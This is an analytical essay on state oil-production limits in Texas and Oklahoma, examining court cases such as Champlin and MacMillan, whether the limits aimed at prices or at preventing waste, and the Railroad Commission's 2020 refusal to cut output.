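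The limits began to fail in 1932, partly because they reduced the income operators needed to repay their debts. Drilling an East Texas well cost $20,000 to $30,000, and independent operators usually borrowed a large part of it. An operator who borrowed $25,000 at 6 percent, to be repaid in equal parts over four years, had to pay $7,750 in the first year. In mid-October 1932, with a limit of 40 barrels a day and a price of $1.04 a barrel, a well could bring in about $15,000 a year. By late January 1933, no well in the field could lawfully produce more than 31 barrels a day, which at 44 cents a barrel brought in about $5,000 a year, before an eighth went to the landowner as royalty.

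Operators in this position produced "hot oil", oil above the legal limit, and sold it at a discount. By July 1932 some refiners were paying 50 cents a barrel for it when the posted price was 98 cents. Observers estimated that 400 trucks were carrying it out of East Texas at night. One operator built a concrete pillbox around a well, supposedly to protect it from marauders, and the pillbox also kept out state inspectors. An Oklahoma company official testified that his company had produced a million barrels over its limit in thirteen months. Refiners who bought legal oil could not compete with gasoline made from hot oil, so posted prices fell too. Lower prices then gave more operators a reason to cheat.

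The rise in price is better evidence than the fall. Oil's price rose more than fivefold while Americans were using less petroleum, prices in general were declining, and potential production was greater than ever. The Depression and the new fields should both have made oil cheaper. The tariff on imported oil that Congress passed in June 1932 may have helped raise the price, but it had already reached 92 cents by April. The most likely cause is that the states had cut output.

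The low starting point exaggerates the gain, though. Mid-continent crude had sold for $1.07 until March 1931, so the October 1932 peak only returned the price to about that level.

Other causes could explain much of the fall in prices from October 1932. The Depression continued, and a new field at Conroe, near the Texas coast, reached a potential output of more than 200,000 barrels a day in six months. But the new wells were not wholly independent of the limits, because a higher price made drilling more attractive. Drillers completed 10,444 oil-producing wells in 1932, up from 6,778 in 1931.

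These figures don't show what the price would have been without limits, and they don't isolate the effect of the market-demand formula. Closing a huge field will raise the price regardless of the governor's stated reason, and from August 1931 to November 1932 Texas law forbade the Railroad Commission to limit output to market demand. When the legislature allowed such limits, the price was about to collapse. A strictly enforced limit based on the maximum efficient rate might also have raised the price, though by less if it let more oil reach the market.

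The price of oil had also fallen earlier, from over $2 a barrel to 35 cents, while Oklahoma's orders limiting output were in force. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this as evidence that the orders did not fix prices. Marshall and Meyers attributed the drop to oil from states that had not yet organised effective limits. A limit can keep the price higher than it would otherwise be even while the price falls.

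### What producers and officials said about price

Marshall and Meyers collected remarks, mostly from the trade press, by people who had asked for the limits or imposed them. In March 1931 Robert Penn of the Oil States Advisory Committee told the Railroad Commission that the committee's purpose was conservation and that it had not mentioned price. Dan Moody, a former governor who represented opponents of the limits, asked why. "Because our attorneys told us we could be concerned only with conservation," Penn replied. He added that all oil men were interested in prices and that the members had discussed prices as individuals.

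Amos Beatty, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, gave two accounts of Texas's oil output limits within two months. In September 1932, when some operators wanted higher production quotas in East Texas, Beatty told reporters that more of the field's oil could be sold only at lower prices, and that he was "thinking about price and price stability". He said he would not use that argument before the Railroad Commission, because the commission dealt only with physical waste. In November he told the institute's annual meeting that Texas's new market-demand law was conservation and "not price fixing or valorization" (government action to hold up a commodity's price).

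Governor Sterling spoke more frankly about prices when the Texas legislature met in special session in 1931 to revise the conservation law. When asked whether low prices were the reason for the session, he agreed that they were and told the legislators that they could have stayed at home if oil had been selling for a dollar or more a barrel. Governor Murray of Oklahoma intended to keep his troops in the oil fields until the price reached a dollar a barrel.

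These remarks vary in value as evidence. Penn and Beatty were advocates, so their words show that they fitted their own arguments to the law, but not that the commissioners did the same. Sterling was explaining why the legislature had met, and legislators who came to Austin because of low prices could still have cared about waste. Low prices also led owners to abandon old wells, so a person could worry about prices and waste at the same time.

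The Railroad Commission's own statement is harder to discount, because the Commission issued the orders. On January 2, 1933, it claimed that the orders had saved the oil operators and royalty owners of Texas more than $2 billion. It also warned that losing control of production would harm state taxes, schools and universities.

The recovery in prices since 1931 could not plausibly have produced that much extra income. At the rates Marshall and Meyers report, the entire country produced less than 1.9 billion barrels in two years, worth under $2 billion at a dollar a barrel. The commission may have counted several more years or put a value on oil still in the ground. Whatever its method, it was claiming credit for making Texas producers better off.

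### Texas allowables up to 1972

Under the Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935, the federal government began to help enforce state production orders by policing interstate shipments of oil produced in breach of them (Handbook of Texas, "Railroad Commission"). The federal Bureau of Mines also issued monthly estimates of demand and divided them among the states. *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (Libecap 1989) treats these shares as a form of quota.

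Libecap describes the arrangement as a government-sponsored cartel. He finds that it raised and stabilised nominal oil prices more than earlier private efforts. When the market weakened, the states maintained the price and divided the politically unpopular cuts in output among themselves. One would expect this pattern if allowables followed demand at an established price.

Time magazine described one such cut in the late 1950s. Texas by then set its monthly limit as a number of producing days. At the request of independent producers, the Railroad Commission reduced the limit for March from eleven days to nine, its lowest ever, which took 513,814 barrels a day off the market. The article reported that heating oil stocks were well above the previous year's level, gasoline stocks were at a record, and refiners in Oklahoma and Texas had cut what they paid for crude, but it did not mention damage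 to reservoirs.

The legal guide *State Non-Utility Regulation of Natural Gas Production, Transportation and Marketing* says that raising prices was a clear purpose of market-demand limits in Texas, but that the state never officially acknowledged this and often denied it. "Never" is a little too strong, given the commission's January 1933 statement.

Texas had less control over the price than its officials suggested. Ernest Thompson, one of the state's three railroad commissioners, claimed in 1935 that Texas had "absolute dominant control of the world price" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2020). The Texas State Library and Archives Commission holds him largely responsible for the "myth" of an all-powerful Railroad Commission. *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) concludes that Texas could change its total output only within a limited range to keep prices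 on target.

Politics also limited how the commission divided the state's total output among producers. Smith and Libecap find that the commission favoured high-cost producers, which reduced the cartel's overall profits. To maximise the industry's profits, it would have let the cheapest wells produce most of the oil. Protecting high-cost wells fits the argument that low prices would force owners to abandon them and lose the oil. It fits equally well with political pressure, since the wells' many owners voted in Texas, and Libecap attributes the pattern to politics.

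The limits stopped affecting prices when demand caught up with supply. According to the commission's chronology, *Railroad Commission Milestones*, Texas wells began producing 365 days a year in 1972. With no idle wells left, the commission could no longer release extra oil to keep prices down, and it had no reason to cut output to support them. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which had used the Texas commission as a model, became the more important influence on prices.

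### The request of March 2020

Texas kept the legal power to limit output to market demand. Its Natural Resources Code still defines waste to include producing oil "in excess of… reasonable market demand" (Jackson Walker, a law firm, 2020). On March 30, 2020, two Texas producers asked the Railroad Commission to use that power. The COVID-19 pandemic had drastically cut demand for oil, and Russia and Saudi Arabia were in a price war.

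The covering letter to Pioneer Natural Resources and Parsley Energy's *Motion Requesting a Market Demand Hearing and Order* (2020) opened with a warning from pipeline companies and other purchasers that they would have little room for oil in May. Pioneer and Parsley cited forecasts of a world surplus of about 1.8 billion barrels in the first half of the year, against at most 1.5 billion barrels of available storage. They argued that producers would have to close wells anyway, and that without an order the closures would be haphazard and cause "economic waste".

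The rest of the letter was mostly about the industry and the state, including falling prices, investment, 361,000 jobs, tax revenue for schools and American independence from foreign oil. The companies also hoped that a Texas limit would encourage other governments to cut production. At a hearing on April 14, Parsley Energy's *Market Demand Hearing* (2020) proposed taking a million barrels a day off the market from May to September, with either the same percentage cut for every operator or larger percentage cuts for larger producers. According to its slides, the cut would limit layoffs and preserve companies' balance sheets.

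The statute counted production beyond demand as waste in itself, so nobody in 2020 had to hide an interest in price, as Penn's committee had. The companies' argument about storage had a possible link to physical waste, but modern producers with full tanks would be more likely to close their wells than to pour oil into pits.

The commission dismissed the request on May 5 by two votes to one. Chairman Wayne Christian said in the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Christian Votes No on Proration* (2020) that companies, not the government, should decide how much to cut. The commission also noted that drilling was already falling because of market forces, according to Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Texas Railroad Commission Extends Rules, Declines Production Cut* (2020).

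According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *Prorationing in Texas Is Out* (2020), all three commissioners agreed that cuts in Texas alone would not significantly affect world production. That is a good objection to a limit meant to support the price, but it would be a weak one to a limit meant to protect a Texas reservoir, which benefits from careful production whatever other countries do. Commissioner Ryan Sitton dissented only in part, because he would have made a finding on the level of reasonable market demand.

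Refineries and pipelines had also told the commission that they had room for another 71 million barrels, enough to hold about two weeks of the state's entire output, or ten weeks of the million barrels a day that Parsley wanted to cut. At the same meeting the commissioners relaxed a rule so that producers could store oil underground in more kinds of rock formation, which eased the storage problem without limiting anyone's production.

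## Champlin and the approval of Oklahoma's limits

In 1930 judges first had to decide whether a state was limiting oil output to prevent waste or to raise the price. The first direct legal challenge to prorationing was *C. C. Julian Oil & Royalties Co. v. Capshaw* (1930), in the Oklahoma Supreme Court. The Julian company held a lease on three lots in an Oklahoma City subdivision and said that its well there could produce 5,000 barrels a day, with a buyer for all of them. According to the company, a state order of July 1930 allowed the field 18¾ percent of its potential, and the commission's local supervisor and a committee of oil operators then cut this to 8⅓ percent. They told Julian to close its well for 65 days and then run it one day in twelve.

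Julian asked for a writ of prohibition, which stops a public body from acting outside its powers. The justices therefore considered only whether the commission had authority to issue orders of this kind, not whether the percentages were reasonable. Julian tried to withdraw the case before they ruled, but the justices refused because state officials needed to know whether the Act was valid.

Five justices upheld the orders. They said the Act's main purpose was to prevent waste, and that the commission had found that oil would be physically lost if the field produced more than pipelines, buyers and proper tanks could take. They also remarked that oil taxes paid for much of the state's schools and government, which is a reason to protect the industry's income as well as its oil.

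The justices disagreed about price. Marshall and Meyers quote one of the five, who admitted that enforcing the Act might influence the price but thought this "merely incidental and not the primary purpose". He thought even the incidental effect fell within the police power, because a government may promote general prosperity. A sixth justice accepted only the result and worried that conservation laws could lead to monopoly. Two dissenters thought that limits based on market demand were a "mere subterfuge" for controlling prices.

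The remark about prosperity went further than the case required. If a state could support oil prices because higher prices made it richer, it would hardly need to prove waste. None of the federal judges who later upheld the same Act relied on the prosperity argument.

### A refiner that used every barrel

Champlin was a more awkward opponent for the state because it wasted no oil at its wells and could use everything it produced, as the U.S. Supreme Court accepted. The orders held its Oklahoma City wells to about 6 percent of their output. It also had nine wells in the Seminole fields and supplied more than 500 wholesale and retail gasoline stations.

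Companies that wholly or partly lacked their own pipelines and refineries operated wells with about 90 percent of the Oklahoma City field's potential output. Pipelines could carry only 11 percent of what that field could produce, compared with 83 percent at Seminole (468,200 of a potential 564,908 barrels a day). This difference helps explain why the commission let Seminole produce a larger share of its potential, which Champlin's side regarded as discrimination.

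Limited pipeline capacity does not explain the whole cut, however. Six percent of the Oklahoma City field's potential is about 179,000 barrels a day, and its pipelines could carry 316,000. The commission applied roughly the same percentage to every well in the field, so more than 40 percent of the pipeline capacity must have been idle. The commission had set the limit by buyers' demand, which was much lower than the pipeline capacity.

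### The division among the trial judges

Three federal judges decided *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* on August 11, 1931. Two of them, Cotteral and Phillips (1931), upheld the orders. They required Champlin to prove the Act unconstitutional and resolved doubts in the state's favour. They conceded that limiting output might indirectly tend to sustain the price of oil, but said that this was not the Act's main purpose and did not make it invalid.

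Cotteral and Phillips relied on fairness as much as on waste. If Champlin alone produced all it could use, it would take more than its share of a pool to which its neighbours had an equal right. They declined to ask whether prorationing was the best solution, because they thought that choice belonged to the legislature. Champlin therefore could not win by showing that stricter rules on storage or gas would have interfered with it less.

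District Judge Kennamer, who dissented from Cotteral and Phillips, agreed that the state could stop actual waste, but he believed the commission wanted a higher price. Section 4 of the Act set out how producers would share a limited output, and he called it a "mere mask" for price-fixing.

He argued in part that section 4 did not divide the oil fairly. It ignored acreage, so an owner with two 5,000-barrel wells on 5 acres could take as much as an owner with two such wells on 20 acres. This is a good criticism of the formula, but it is not evidence that officials wanted to raise the price of oil. Kennamer's point about separate fields is better evidence of that aim. The Act required the commission to prevent unreasonable discrimination between one reservoir and another, and the commission divided the state's total market among distant fields. Wells at Oklahoma City could not drain oil from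 Seminole, 65 miles away, so the commission was dividing sales between those fields rather than protecting owners from drainage.

Kennamer also pointed out that the commission had not limited the waste of gas in the Oklahoma City field. Lawyers told the court, without contradiction, that one 18-barrel oil well was using more than 3 million cubic feet of gas for each barrel. A commission chiefly concerned with reservoir pressure would have dealt with that well early. The commission's orders did save some gas, because a well that produces less oil usually releases less gas too, and a witness for the state estimated that an unrestrained field would waste $29.4 million worth of gas and gasoline in a year. Kennamer's example shows that the commission was preventing waste badly, and it gives some reason to doubt that preventing waste was its main concern.

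The trial court had found that without limits the surplus would "inevitably" go into earthen storage. Kennamer observed that the commission already had a rule against earthen storage, and that there was no evidence anyone had stored oil that way in recent years. Cotteral and Phillips, the majority, did not explain why that rule would fail, even though much of the expected surface loss depended on its failing. They could have replied that nobody needed earthen storage while the limits were in force, and that inspectors could not have enforced the rule against so much surplus oil.

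Kennamer's most dramatic evidence came from Governor Murray. A few days before the final arguments, Murray announced that he would close Oklahoma's prorated wells unless buyers raised the price to a dollar a barrel. He then closed them, including Champlin's, and claimed authority from the same Act. Kennamer treated this as the state's own interpretation of the law. It was Murray's interpretation, but the commission, not the governor, had issued the orders Champlin was challenging, and it had issued them before the proclamation.

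### Justice Butler's argument

In 1932 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the orders and the parts of the Act they were based on. Justice Butler, who wrote the opinion, adopted the trial court's findings of fact and reasoned as follows.

1. Landowners in Oklahoma do not have absolute title to the oil beneath them, only a right to capture it, which the state may regulate to prevent unnecessary loss.
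2. Champlin's full flow would use up shared gas pressure and reduce the oil finally recovered, however carefully the company used its own barrels.
3. The other owners would have to produce faster in self-defence, which would use up still more pressure.
4. Many of those owners had no transport, suitable storage or buyers, so large quantities of their oil would go to waste on the surface.
5. Champlin had not shown that giving each producer a proportional share of a limited total was an unreasonable way to prevent these losses.

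Butler contrasted oil with coal and iron, which stay where they are, so the argument would not apply to a coal mine.

Butler counted the neighbours' losses against Champlin, in effect making it answerable for what other people would do in response to its lawful production. This went beyond the Indiana and Wyoming cases he cited, in which the companies had vented or burned the gas themselves. Kennamer had thought those cases irrelevant for that reason.

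The argument about pressure cannot by itself justify a limit as low as 6 percent. It shows that the pool should not produce at its full potential, but not that production at 12 percent, or even 20, would have harmed the reservoir. To justify a limit set at the amount buyers would take, Butler needed the argument about owners without buyers. He never discussed an intermediate limit, and he could easily avoid doing so because Champlin claimed a right to the whole flow of its wells. The U.S. Supreme Court could reject that claim without deciding how large a cut the reservoir needed.

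Champlin also objected that the orders restricted interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Butler replied that the orders applied only to production, not to the sale or transport of oil. He treated production as a form of mining and held that it was not part of interstate commerce, even if the oil left the state immediately.

### Why the price clause did not matter

Under the law at the time, a state could regulate prices only in a business "affected with a public interest", such as a railway or other public utility. Champlin argued that producing oil was a private business. Butler said that he did not have to consider this, because the orders did not regulate what anyone charged. If he had found that they fixed prices, he would have had to decide whether the oil business was affected with a public interest.

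The state's position on section 2, the Act's own price clause, was weak. The majority in *Julian* had declined to assume that they would uphold the clause, and according to Kennamer, the state's lawyers conceded before the trial that it was invalid as price-fixing.

Butler avoided ruling on section 2 by treating it as separable from the sections the orders were based on. The Act provided that if one part was invalid, the others should stand, and Butler inferred that the legislature would probably have passed the rest without section 2. The remaining sections were enough to run a system of limits, so Champlin would have gained nothing even if the U.S. Supreme Court had struck section 2 down.

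Kennamer had already made the best objection to this. An invalid clause can still be evidence of what the legislators intended, and he read "market demand" in the other sections as demand at the price that section 2 prescribed. Butler explained why the other sections could operate alone, but not why the legislature had passed them. The commission had left section 2 unused for sixteen years, however, so the clause is better evidence of what the legislators wanted in 1915 than of what the commissioners wanted in 1930.

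### The finding that the orders did not affect the price

The trial court found that none of the commission's orders had the purpose or effect of fixing the price of oil. Butler thought the finding about effect had strong support, because the price had fallen from over $2 a barrel to 35 cents by the time of the trial and the commission had never limited production to less than market demand.

Marshall and Meyers objected to ending the comparison at the trial. The price had recovered to almost a dollar by the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, and they blamed the earlier fall on unrestrained production from fields in other states.

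The orders may have kept the price from falling further. With the Oklahoma City field producing at 6 percent of its potential, its pipelines could have carried about 137,000 more barrels a day, over 5 percent of national output in July 1931. Producers would almost certainly have had to accept less than 35 cents a barrel to sell that much extra oil in a glut.

Butler's other fact, about market demand, proves little if the commission measured demand at the posted price, as Kennamer believed. Ray Collins, who recommended demand figures to the commission for most of the state, confirmed in his testimony that it did. He had never tried to find buyers below the posted price, because he thought it would be nearly impossible to find anyone willing to sell for less.

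One can defend Butler by noting that an appeal court has to work from the trial record, and the price recovered after the trial. The recovery also began when troops closed wells in two states, so it was not clear evidence of the effect of the commission's orders. Champlin had the burden of proof, and the trial judges had heard the witnesses.

This is a good reply to the complaint about the recovery, but it does not address Collins's testimony at the trial or East Texas, which was already producing heavily by then. The burden of proof would also have justified only the narrower statement that Champlin had failed to prove an effect on price, whereas Butler accepted a finding that there was no effect.

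The finding makes more sense if "fixing" a price means naming one. In the opinion they issued with their findings of fact, Cotteral and Phillips conceded that the limits might help to sustain the price, so they can hardly have meant that the limits had no influence on it. Read narrowly, the finding is correct, because the commission neither named a price nor forbade sales below one. The finding leaves open whether the orders raised the price of oil, which they probably did.

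### Umpires paid by the producers

The commission's supervisors, known as umpires, began as private employees. According to Marshall and Meyers, a group of Oklahoma producers hired an umpire in late 1926 to regulate output at Seminole, after the price of oil had fallen uncomfortably low. The commission officially approved him in 1927, but the legislature had not funded such staff, so the producers kept paying him.

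By the time Champlin sued, there were two umpires, Collins for most of the state and Otto Bradford for Oklahoma City. They supervised the measuring of wells, compared each well's output with the oil shipped from it, and reported violations. Most producers in each field shared the cost in proportion to their output, and unpaid committees of producers helped. Champlin complained that its competitors were paying the people who helped decide how much oil it could produce.

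None of the trial judges liked the arrangement. Cotteral and Phillips thought it "subject to condemnation" because it made people suspicious of the commission, and said it should end. They still upheld the orders, because Champlin had not proved dishonesty or favouritism and the legislature had met without stopping the practice. Kennamer would have struck the orders down. One umpire earned $24,000 a year plus a large expense account and the other $7,200, and Kennamer compared them to a judge who has a financial stake in convicting the defendant. Even the governor's lawyer had called the system iniquitous.

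Butler was less troubled. He wrote that the commission needed agents to do its work and that Champlin had not shown that these agents had put the company at any disadvantage. He would not defeat the Act's purpose merely because interested producers, rather than the legislature, had paid the agents' salaries.

He also wrote that the umpires had only gathered the information the commission needed. That understates the role of Collins, who had recommended how much demand the commission should assign to Seminole and most other fields. The commissioners did make the final decisions, after notice and a hearing. But even an honest umpire may favour the producers who pay him. If they are content with the posted price, he has little reason to ask how much more oil buyers would take at a lower one. The U.S. Supreme Court required proof of bias, and a competitor would find that kind very hard to prove.

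### A penalty too vague to enforce

Champlin did win on one point. It had been producing more than the orders allowed, and on May 28, 1931, Oklahoma's attorney general asked a state court to appoint a receiver to manage the company's wells. The federal judges blocked that suit in June and temporarily let Champlin produce up to 10,000 barrels a day.

The attorney general had relied on section 9 of the Act, which allowed a receiver to run the wells of anyone who violated the Act and to sell the oil. Butler held that this was a punishment, though the state described it as a way to prevent further violations. A single violation was enough to trigger a receivership, even if there was no longer any reason to restrain production, and the Act set no limit on how long the receivership could last. The owner could not insist that the receiver hold oil back for a better market or send it to the owner's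 refinery.

Butler held that section 9 was void under the due process clause because a law that punishes people has to tell them what they must not do. He found that neither the common law nor the oil industry gave the Act's terms a definite enough meaning, and that what counted as waste depended on many changing conditions. Section 4 did not give a producer acting alone a workable standard either, because the producer would have had to measure every well in the field regularly, including its competitors', to work out its lawful share.

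In *Julian*, the Oklahoma Supreme Court had rejected a complaint that the same words were too vague, noting that the state had a great school of petroleum engineering and that the commission could consult experts. The two rulings are compatible because they concern different readers of the Act. A commission can hold hearings, take advice and turn "waste" into a limit in barrels that a producer can obey. Section 9 punished violations of the Act itself, so a producer could have lost its wells without ever being told how many barrels it could produce.

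The Act also made any violation a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to 30 days in jail, or both. The U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on this section because nobody had threatened to prosecute Champlin under it, but the reasoning about vagueness would apply equally to it.

The commission could still hold producers in contempt for disobeying its orders and fine them up to $500 a day. That might not have deterred a large producer, since a company selling 2,000 barrels a day above its allowable at 35 cents a barrel would have taken in an extra $700 a day. The trial judges noted that the state could also ask a court for an injunction against a producer that ignored the orders.

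### Whether a price purpose would have been fatal

In *Champlin*, the Court upheld the orders in force at the time of trial, on the facts found there. Butler wrote that percentages valid at one time might become unjust at another, and that the company could sue again if it could show that conditions had changed. The result might have been different for a reservoir with fewer stranded owners, or for a field with spare tanks and plenty of buyers.

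The decision also left the orders open to attack under Oklahoma law. In later cases the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that all the prorationing orders entered between November 1, 1931, and April 10, 1933, were void on their face, and that the state could not punish anyone for disobeying them. It said the same of similar orders from December 1930 and January 1931, when Champlin was already under restriction.

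Champlin failed to prove its claim about price, so the case left open whether such proof would have invalidated the orders. Butler said that the company could obtain an injunction against any order it proved to be unauthorised or "unjust and arbitrary", and noted that it had not shown the existing orders to be "otherwise invalid". Marshall and Meyers inferred that proof of a price-fixing effect might be enough to stop an order, but they expected such challenges to fail because any real conservation programme affects the price.

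Butler's words only weakly support that inference, since neither phrase mentions price. His handling of the facts supports it better. He relied on the finding that the orders had neither the purpose nor the effect of fixing prices to avoid deciding whether the state could regulate prices in the oil business at all. If he had thought the answer made no difference, he could have said so and left the price of oil out of the opinion.

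However, an order's purpose would probably have mattered more than its effect on price. Cotteral and Phillips had expressly held that an indirect effect on price was harmless, and nothing in Butler's opinion contradicts them. An order issued only to raise the price would have been much more likely to be struck down. The state's lawyers had already given up on the Act's open price clause, and Butler defended the orders solely as a reasonable way to prevent waste.

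A limit is difficult to judge when the commission behind it wants both to save oil and to raise its price, as Oklahoma's probably did. Cotteral and Phillips asked what the *main* purpose was, as one of the justices in *Julian* had done. Butler did not adopt that test. He accepted that raising the price was not a purpose, so the U.S. Supreme Court never had to decide whether to uphold a limit that did prevent waste if the officials behind it were proved to have also wanted higher oil prices.

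## Texas limits under a law that excluded economic waste

Oklahoma's 1915 Act mentioned market demand in its definition of waste, which gave the state's orders a statutory basis. The Texas Railroad Commission limited output in much the same way, but its statute did not mention market demand or limits on output and expressly excluded "economic waste". Producers sued in 1931 and 1932 and defeated the commission more than once in federal court.

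### The Texas definition from 1929 to 1932

Texas law prohibited producing, transporting, storing or using oil or gas in a way that constituted waste. In 1929 legislators added that waste did not include economic waste. The term had its ordinary meaning and also covered the needless escape of gas, water flooding into oil-bearing rock, underground waste and unnecessary fire hazards. Another article required the Railroad Commission to do "all things necessary" to conserve oil and gas. The commission had only general provisions like these to rely on when it began limiting output across the state in August 1930.

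In August 1931 the legislature passed an Act that expressly let the commission limit a pool's output and divide it among the wells to prevent physical waste, as long as the division was fair. The same Act barred the commission from limiting production, "directly or indirectly", to market demand. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, many Texans distrusted any measure that seemed likely to help big business or raise the price of gasoline.

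In November 1932 legislators removed the ban and declared production beyond reasonable market demand to be waste. The new Act's summary in the Texas Legislature's *The Laws of Texas, 1931-1933* shows that the commission could now investigate market demand, require sworn statements about it and divide it among fields. The commission also had to protect consumers' interests and could not restrict marginal wells, the weakest ones.

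### A cut from 50,000 barrels to 1,455

Alfred MacMillan operated wells in the East Texas field that could produce 50,000 barrels a day, and he had a contract to sell large quantities of the oil. Under an order of April 1931, the commission's umpire limited him to 1,455 barrels a day, less than 3 percent of the wells' potential. He was already running the wells carefully and producing far less than they could.

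On July 28, 1931, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled for MacMillan in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission of Texas*. Judge Hutcheson, writing for the three judges, found that the commission had set the limit without testing MacMillan's wells or the field to learn how much each owner could take without physical waste. One witness described the figure as "so low as definitely to be on the safe side". The commission openly based its limits in other Texas fields on buyers' nominations, and the judges concluded that it was covertly pursuing the same result in East Texas. In May 1931 the commission had also written to pipeline companies, asking them to refuse any oil produced in breach of its order.

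The commission's best defence was that slow, even production would delay the advance of water and eventually let the field yield more oil. Hutcheson accepted that this might happen, but thought it largely speculation until somebody tested the field. He also pointed out that an order closing every well would have the same relation to physical waste as the commission's order, differing only in degree. A closed well wastes no oil, so if any saving of oil justified a limit, the commission could justify any limit, including zero production.

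By the same reasoning, a commission that cuts output below what a reservoir can safely produce needs evidence that the extra cut also saves oil. The Railroad Commission had no such evidence for East Texas, so Hutcheson treated any oil savings from its order as accidental.

The commission had based its limit on no tests, and in a later case Hutcheson found that it had prevented them. One can object that he asked too much of the commission, because drillers had discovered the field only six months before the order, testing takes time, and damage to a reservoir is hard to undo. Those reasons would have made a low temporary limit easy to defend if the commission had used the time to measure how much oil the field could produce without damage.

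The commission's supporters argued that it could have openly declared its main purpose to be reducing supply, so long as the order actually prevented physical waste in a reasonable way. MacMillan's lawyers also conceded that motive would not matter if the order had a substantial relation to conserving oil. The case therefore depended on whether the oil savings were substantial or accidental, and the missing tests were important evidence on that point.

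Hutcheson held that the commission had acted on "usurped powers". No Texas statute directed it to balance supply with demand, the 1929 amendment excluded economic waste from its authority, and the state's antitrust laws punished private companies for agreeing to restrict supply. He did not decide whether the order also violated the U.S. Constitution. The judgment protected only MacMillan and his fellow plaintiff, although they had asked the judges to stop the commission from enforcing the order against anyone in the field.

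### The Panhandle evidence

In *Danciger Oil & Refining Co. v. Railroad Commission* (1932), the Texas Court of Appeals upheld a similar order for the Panhandle district, in the far north of the state. Danciger's 42 wells there could produce about 5,200 barrels a day. A January 1931 order cut them to about a quarter of that. Like Champlin, Danciger refined its own oil, so it did not need to store any or reduce its output.

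The court had a much fuller record than the one Hutcheson described. The Panhandle could produce 140,000 barrels a day and had a market for about 40,000. Some major buyers had left in November 1930. About 220 leases had no outlet for their oil, while other wells ran at full capacity. Owners had stored about 18 million barrels in the district. The court found that uneven production was causing losses underground and excessive storage was causing losses above ground. It also found that a uniform limit set at market demand would tend to reduce both.

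Danciger argued that a limit set by market demand must be aimed at economic waste, which the law excluded. The court replied that the commission could not issue an order designed to affect prices or prevent economic waste, but could use an economic standard if economic conditions were causing physical waste. Market demand was such a standard because the lack of buyers had produced the uneven withdrawals and the overflowing storage. The court considered any resulting rise in the price of oil incidental.

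The distinction between using a standard and having a purpose is sound. A city that bans lorries from a bridge on market days is using a commercial calendar to protect the bridge, even if it does not care about trade. But either can produce the same limit, so the limit alone will not show which explains it. One test is what the commission would do if the physical problem went away while demand stayed low. If every lease had a steel tank and a fair share of the buyers, a commission that used demand only to prevent loss could let owners produce more and store it, while a commission trying to support the price would keep the limit where it was.

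The Panhandle figures fit either explanation. The commission cut the district's limit from 80,000 barrels a day in August 1930 to 40,000 in January 1931. A reservoir's safe rate is unlikely to halve in five months, but a district can lose half its buyers in that time. The court could answer that the loss of buyers was what had left the 220 leases idle. Even so, the limit would help the owners of those leases only if the remaining buyers could no longer get enough oil from their usual wells and connected to the idle ones. The opinion gives no figure for what the reservoir could safely produce, so the court approved a cut of 100,000 barrels a day without knowing how much of it protected the reservoir.

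Danciger objected that the order named storage as a cause of waste but did not prohibit it, and so burdened producers who stored nothing. The judges doubted that they could have upheld the order if storage had been the main cause of waste. They relied instead on the underground losses, to which Danciger might be contributing no matter how well it handled its own oil.

They also disagreed with *MacMillan* about the statute. They read its list of kinds of waste as examples only, and thought the duty to prevent waste implied a power to choose any reasonable method. They thought "economic waste" probably meant a producer's own financial loss, such as spending more on a well than its oil would bring in. They noted that Oklahoma, Kansas and California had recognised prorationing as a way to prevent physical waste.

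The reading of the general powers is persuasive, since a commission told to prevent waste can hardly do so if the legislature has to list every method in advance. The comparison with other states is weaker, because Oklahoma and Kansas had passed laws providing for limits on output, which suggests that their legislators thought the point needed stating. The narrow meaning of economic waste is also doubtful. By 1929 people in the oil industry were arguing about overproduction, and few legislators can have worried that the Railroad Commission would stop companies from drilling unprofitable wells.

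### Why neither judgment lasted

Higher courts set aside both judgments without deciding which one was right. On December 12, 1932, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Hutcheson's decree in *Railroad Commission v. Macmillan* (1932) and ordered the lower court to dismiss the suit. The order is one sentence followed by three citations. Four months later, in *Coyne v. Prouty* (1933), the Court cited it as authority for dismissing a case as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. This suggests that the order was not a victory for the commission, though it could easily be read as one.

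The Texas Supreme Court gave fuller reasons in *Danciger Oil & Refining Co. of Texas v. Railroad Commission of Texas* (1933). The order against Danciger had expired and the legislature had changed the law, so a ruling would have had little practical value. The court reversed both lower courts' decisions before dismissing the case, because otherwise the record would still have shown that Danciger had violated a valid order.

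This outcome was likely because the commission's orders expired quickly. The first statewide order ran for 90 days, the next for 60 and the one Danciger challenged for less than 70, while an appeal could take more than a year. A producer who lost at trial might never get a ruling from a higher court, and one who won might have to sue again over the next order. The two opinions are still useful for their reasoning, but neither settled what the 1929 law allowed.

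### Martial law and the allowable for each well

Governor Sterling proclaimed martial law in East Texas on August 16, 1931, less than three weeks after *MacMillan* and four days after the legislature banned limits based on market demand. Troops closed the wells. The field reopened on September 5 under a commission order that limited output to 400,000 barrels a day, according to Stephen F. Austin State University's *The general restored order in East Texas field*.

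On October 13 several owners of oil leases sued the commission, and a federal judge temporarily barred it from limiting them to less than 5,000 barrels a day per well. The commission obeyed. The governor then ordered General Jacob Wolters, who commanded the troops, to enforce the commission's latest limit of 165 barrels as a military order. The governor lowered that limit twice within a month. Earlier that summer, Wolters had warned the legislature on behalf of the oil company Texaco that overproduction would bankrupt producers and ruin thousands of wells.

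The table shows the limit for each well on different dates. The first and last figures come from Marshall and Meyers, and those for the period of military control come from the U.S. Supreme Court. The 1932 figure is the field's limit divided by its number of wells.

| Date | Barrels a day for each well | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| September 1931 | 225 | Railroad Commission |
| October 10, 1931 | 165 | Railroad Commission, then enforced by the governor |
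| October 28, 1931 | 150 | Governor |
| November 6, 1931 | 125 | Governor |
| By the hearing on the governor's orders | 100 | Governor |
| Between July and October 1932 | Under 47 | Railroad Commission |
| End of 1932 | About 30 | Railroad Commission |

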